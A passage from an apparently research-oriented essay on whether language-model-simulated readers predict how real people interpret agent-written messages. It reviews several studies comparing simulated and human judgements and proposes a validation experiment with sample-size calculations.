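|---|---|---|---|---|
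| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Open to the view | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The milder words had no detectable effect on people, but they changed all four of the simulated readers' ratings. The simulation correctly predicted that rephrasing would work better than swapping words. It would therefore have helped an editor choose between the two, but would have misled them about whether swapping words was worth the trouble.

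Five other OpenAI models, which hadn't written the headlines, also predicted that the milder words would work, so the error wasn't just o3-mini overrating its own edits. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the rephrased headlines.

The simulated readers seem to have given too much weight to the wording. Among people, familiarity with a topic strongly predicted trust in the headline (0.87 points for a typical difference in familiarity), but among the simulated readers it hardly mattered (0.03 points). Another 100 conservatives who saw the old and new wording side by side rated the milder version as slightly less biased (59 against 63 on a 100-point scale). People can apparently notice such a change when they compare two versions, but a recipient normally sees only one.

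The simulated readers had none of the drafter's context, so this is model error. Feroz and Kunst didn't test simulated readers who knew that the rewriting was meant to reduce bias, so we can't tell whether that knowledge would have made the predictions worse. They also measured what readers thought of the headlines, not what readers understood the headlines to mean.

Models can also respond too little to changes in wording. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 short descriptions of moral and immoral acts. People rated "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" −2.9 on average, where negative numbers mean immoral. When "shame" became "shave", their average rose to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. People also excused somebody who closed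 a lift door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, but the model didn't.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and today's models may well notice the mosquito. But one word can also decide which files a support lead deletes, so a check of a simulated reader should include pairs of messages that differ by a single word.

Capable models can be more accurate than the readers they simulate. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model playing the participants in an experiment on spotting AI-written text was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the real participants. Soós and colleagues tried to counter this "hyper-accuracy distortion" with a forgetful simulator.

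### How the 2023 system compared with people

Liu and colleagues built a system that wrote candidate messages and had simulated audiences choose among them, and they also collected human ratings. They used GPT-4 and eight invented scenarios, including an airline's statement after a crash and a barista hoping for a tip. In each scenario, the system used three ordinary pieces of advice and one unorthodox one to write 30 messages, and the simulated audiences compared all 435 possible pairs.

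In Britain, 652 people gave 12,180 ratings from 0 to 10, about 20 for each message. Agreement is the share of message pairs in which the simulated audiences preferred the message that people rated higher, with a tie counting as half. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

| Scenario | All pairs | Pairs at least 1 point apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a secret with a colleague | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Launching a phone | 0.67 | 0.83 |
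| Arguing with a husband | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Serving a customer | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Responding to a plane crash | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Haggling over a vase | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Telling a white lie on a date | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Writing a dating profile | 0.41 | 0.31 |

In the five scenarios with the highest agreement, the simulation did better when people had a clearer preference, as a useful simulation should, but with the dating profile it did worse. GPT-4 had apparently misjudged what people like in a profile, so simulating more readers of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

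Where agreement was low, the system's advice didn't help. In the plane crash scenario, people rated the message it chose 7.95, against an average of 6.03 for all 30 messages. In the dating profile scenario, they rated the chosen message 5.05, below the average of 5.41. In the haggling scenario, GPT-4 liked one unorthodox piece of advice more than people did, which was for the buyer to offer to promote the seller on social media in return for a discount. Without that advice, agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.69.

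Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-4's predictions with the votes of real readers. They took 500 pairs of comments from five Reddit forums and had the model predict which comment in each pair had received more votes. Playing a user of the forum barely improved its accuracy, which was about 72%, compared with 71% when it simply reasoned about the comments.

Giving the simulated user a taste for funny comments mattered much more, raising accuracy from 60% to 70.5% on a cooking forum but lowering it from 79.4% to 61.9% on a social science forum with strict rules. A guess about a support lead's background could likewise make a prediction much better or much worse. But votes measure what readers liked, and a reader can vote for a comment they misunderstood.

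### The boy's secret

The white-lie scenario looks like a natural test of the curse of knowledge. A teenage boy is on a date at a shopping centre. The girl comes out of a changing room in a black denim jacket and asks what he thinks. The scenario says he secretly thinks it doesn't look good on her at all, but has decided to compliment it. She doesn't know this, so it shouldn't affect how she takes his answer.

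The appendix shows how the secret could reach the simulated girl. In one prompt, GPT-4 receives the entire scenario, including the boy's opinion, and describes the girl's role. In another, it receives the same scenario and writes the question she will answer. The description and the question then become the simulated girl's instructions. Whether she learned the secret depends on what GPT-4 put in the description, which the paper doesn't print.

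The paper prints one of her answers. The boy tells her that the style "can be a bit tricky to pull off" but that she can make anything look good. The simulated girl takes this as admiration for her fashion sense and shows no sign of knowing what he really thinks. But Lee and colleagues found that simulated people can be influenced by things they deny knowing, so her answer doesn't rule out that his real opinion influenced it.

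The human raters also had to imagine the date. They read a scenario and answered "as the girl". Liu and colleagues don't reproduce the exact text the raters saw, but if it was the scenario in the appendix, the raters knew the secret too. They would then have been in the same position as Keysar's readers, who knew that the meal had been bad and had to guess how June would read the note.

Comparing a simulated reader with real people can detect the curse of knowledge only if those people lack the information that the simulated reader should be ignoring. Suppose the human raters and the simulated girl both know the secret, and both mark down the remark about a tricky style because they recognise it as veiled criticism. Their ratings agree, but a girl who had heard only the remark might have been delighted by it.

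The hidden opinion doesn't explain the low agreement of 0.43 either. Agreement was even lower for the dating profile, a scenario with no hidden opinion. It was highest in the scenario where Mary tells her colleague Carla a secret because she wants to become closer friends, a motive Carla doesn't know. GPT-4 may have been bad at judging romance.

The human ratings were also less consistent than they look. Two halves of the white-lie raters agreed very well across all the messages (0.90, where 1 is perfect), but some of those messages were deliberately irrelevant and everybody disliked them. Among the messages that used only ordinary advice, agreement between the halves was 0.49. This noise would pull the simulation's agreement with the human raters towards chance (0.50), so it can explain why the simulation did no better than chance, but not why it did slightly worse.

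### Asking instead of imagining

Simulating a reader is a way of imagining someone else's point of view. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people predict another person more accurately when they try to take that person's perspective. The experiments found no consistent benefit, and accuracy tended to fall slightly. In a survey of 336 people, 68% of the answers said that taking the other person's perspective would improve accuracy.

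Their last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. In 104 couples, one partner predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some predictors used whatever method they liked and were off by 1.46 points on average. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves, and were off by 1.71. A third group spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements and were off by 0.88.

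Those who asked also got 8.6 of the 20 answers exactly right, compared with 4.9 for those who used their own method and 4.0 for those who imagined their partner's day. Confidence was no guide to accuracy, as the three groups thought they had got 14.8, 12.6 and 13.5 right, respectively.

People unsurprisingly did better after hearing the answers, although they still had to turn a conversation into numbers. The more useful finding is that couples who discussed only half of the statements improved on those and not on the rest. Similarly, an agent that learns how the support team answers customers will be no better at predicting what the lead understands by "exports". It has to ask about the right thing, such as which folders on the shared drive the team still needs.

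Eyal and colleagues also stress that a less self-centred prediction isn't necessarily more accurate. Partners often hold similar opinions, so someone who stops assuming agreement may move away from the right answer. Similarly, removing the test copies from a simulated reader's context doesn't necessarily make the simulation more accurate, so the remedies need to be tested with real recipients.

### A test with real recipients

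The test would start with perhaps 100 messages that agents wrote late in long sessions. The researchers should draw them at random, because choosing messages that look ambiguous would exaggerate the problem. Before anyone reads a message, the agent that wrote it would record the intended result, for example "delete the folder migration-test and keep everything else".

Each message needs about 40 readers, but most messages have only one recipient. A notice to a whole department has enough already. For a message to one support lead, the researchers could recruit people who do the same job and show them the folders and e-mails the real lead had seen. These stand-ins would lack some of the lead's memories, so the sample should also include many messages read by their real recipients.

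The recipients see the message but none of the drafter's context. They may ask a question before saying what they think the message means and what they would do. Each person reads only one version of a message and only a few messages overall. They should not know that the study is about misunderstandings, or they will start looking for them.

The same model then plays the recipient under four conditions:

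- with the drafter's full context
- with the message and the rationale
- with the message alone
- with the message and the recipient's background

Everything else stays the same, including the questions, which are the ones that the human recipients answered. People who don't know where an answer came from compare it with the intended result, as in the two-step procedure described earlier. For each message and condition, the outcome is:

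error = share of simulated readers who reach the intended reading − share of recipients who do

Comparing simulated readers with real ones is a stricter standard than some researchers apply. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes validations in which people judge how believable a simulation is. But a believable simulation may not match a real reader. The agent's first simulated support lead, for example, was believable in thinking the message was short and clear.

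The researchers should also record the predictions before any recipient sees a message. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 people who had answered a survey in Baltimore in 2025, and registered its answers to 22 questions planned for 2026. Then 1,161 residents answered the real survey. The model couldn't have memorised the residents' answers, because they hadn't given them yet.

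The simulation ranked the questions fairly well by their average answers, with a correlation of 0.71. To see how well any prediction could have done, Bafna and colleagues split the real respondents into two random halves and compared them. The halves correlated at 0.98, so most of the shortfall came from the model. Two simple statistical methods reached only about 0.2. A test of simulated readers should report the same kinds of comparison, since a simulation isn't worth running if it predicts no better than a fixed guess, such as that 80% of readers will understand any message.

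The simulation was much worse at predicting which questions would divide people (0.31, against 0.92 between the two halves), and its answers varied less than real ones. This is a bad sign for message checking, because an ambiguous message divides its readers. But the questions were about topics such as walking habits and local shops, and the study didn't examine how people understood the questions.

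### How many readers and how many messages

If a share p of all possible recipients would understand a message, and n of them read it, the standard error of the measured share is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is largest when p is 0.5. With 40 recipients, that maximum is √(0.25 / 40), or 0.079. If 20 of the 40 understand "the old exports", the true share is probably between about 0.35 and 0.65. That is precise enough to show that the prediction of 0.95 from the agent's own session in the earlier example was too high. The isolated reader's prediction of 0.70 is only two and a half standard errors from the observed 0.50, so a single message would give weaker evidence of model error.

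Judging a remedy requires averaging over many messages, and the number of messages matters more than the number of real readers per message. Suppose a simulated reader's true errors vary between messages with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 messages and 40 real readers per message, the standard error of the average error is about 0.031. Doubling the readers per message leaves it almost unchanged, while doubling the messages lowers it to 0.022.

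Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average error, as they did for Soós and colleagues, so the researchers should also report the average size of the error regardless of its sign. This figure will never reach zero, because each share is measured on a sample of recipients. If half of all recipients would understand each message and 40 of them read it, even a perfect prediction would miss the measured share by about 0.06 on average.

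### Which result would support which remedy

The table shows five invented outcomes for messages that half of the recipients understand. The first four columns give the average share of simulated readers who understand the message as intended.

| Full context | Rationale | Message alone | Recipient's background | Remedy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.52 | New session without the rationale |
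| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | New session, with or without the rationale |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.52 | Describing the recipient's background |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | Another kind of simulated reader, or real ones |
| 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | None, so the agent can use its own session |

The third outcome doesn't show whether the agent needs a new session or could simply add the missing background to its own. A fifth condition would settle this by giving the reader both the full context and the recipient's background, as in the earlier example of adding the archive to the agent's session. A sixth condition, with the rationale and the background, would show whether the rationale still does harm once the reader knows what the recipient knows.

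A simulated reader with only the message may also be too cautious and predict, say, that 5% of recipients will understand it when 50% do. Its error is then as large as that of the agent's own session but does much less harm, so the researchers should also count the decisions that the predictions would lead to. For each kind of simulated reader, they could count how many unclear messages (those that fewer than, say, 80% of recipients understood) it would have stopped and how many clear ones it would have held up.

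Schröder and colleagues repeat the general objection that anyone who needs people to validate a simulation could simply use those people instead. Testing 100 messages with 40 readers each takes 4,000 human readings. That could be worth it for a company whose agents send thousands of similar messages a week, if the results carry over to new messages. Schröder and colleagues doubt that they do, and want a fresh validation for every new application. An agent with only one message to send, about one shared drive, can instead ask the support lead which folders the team still needs.
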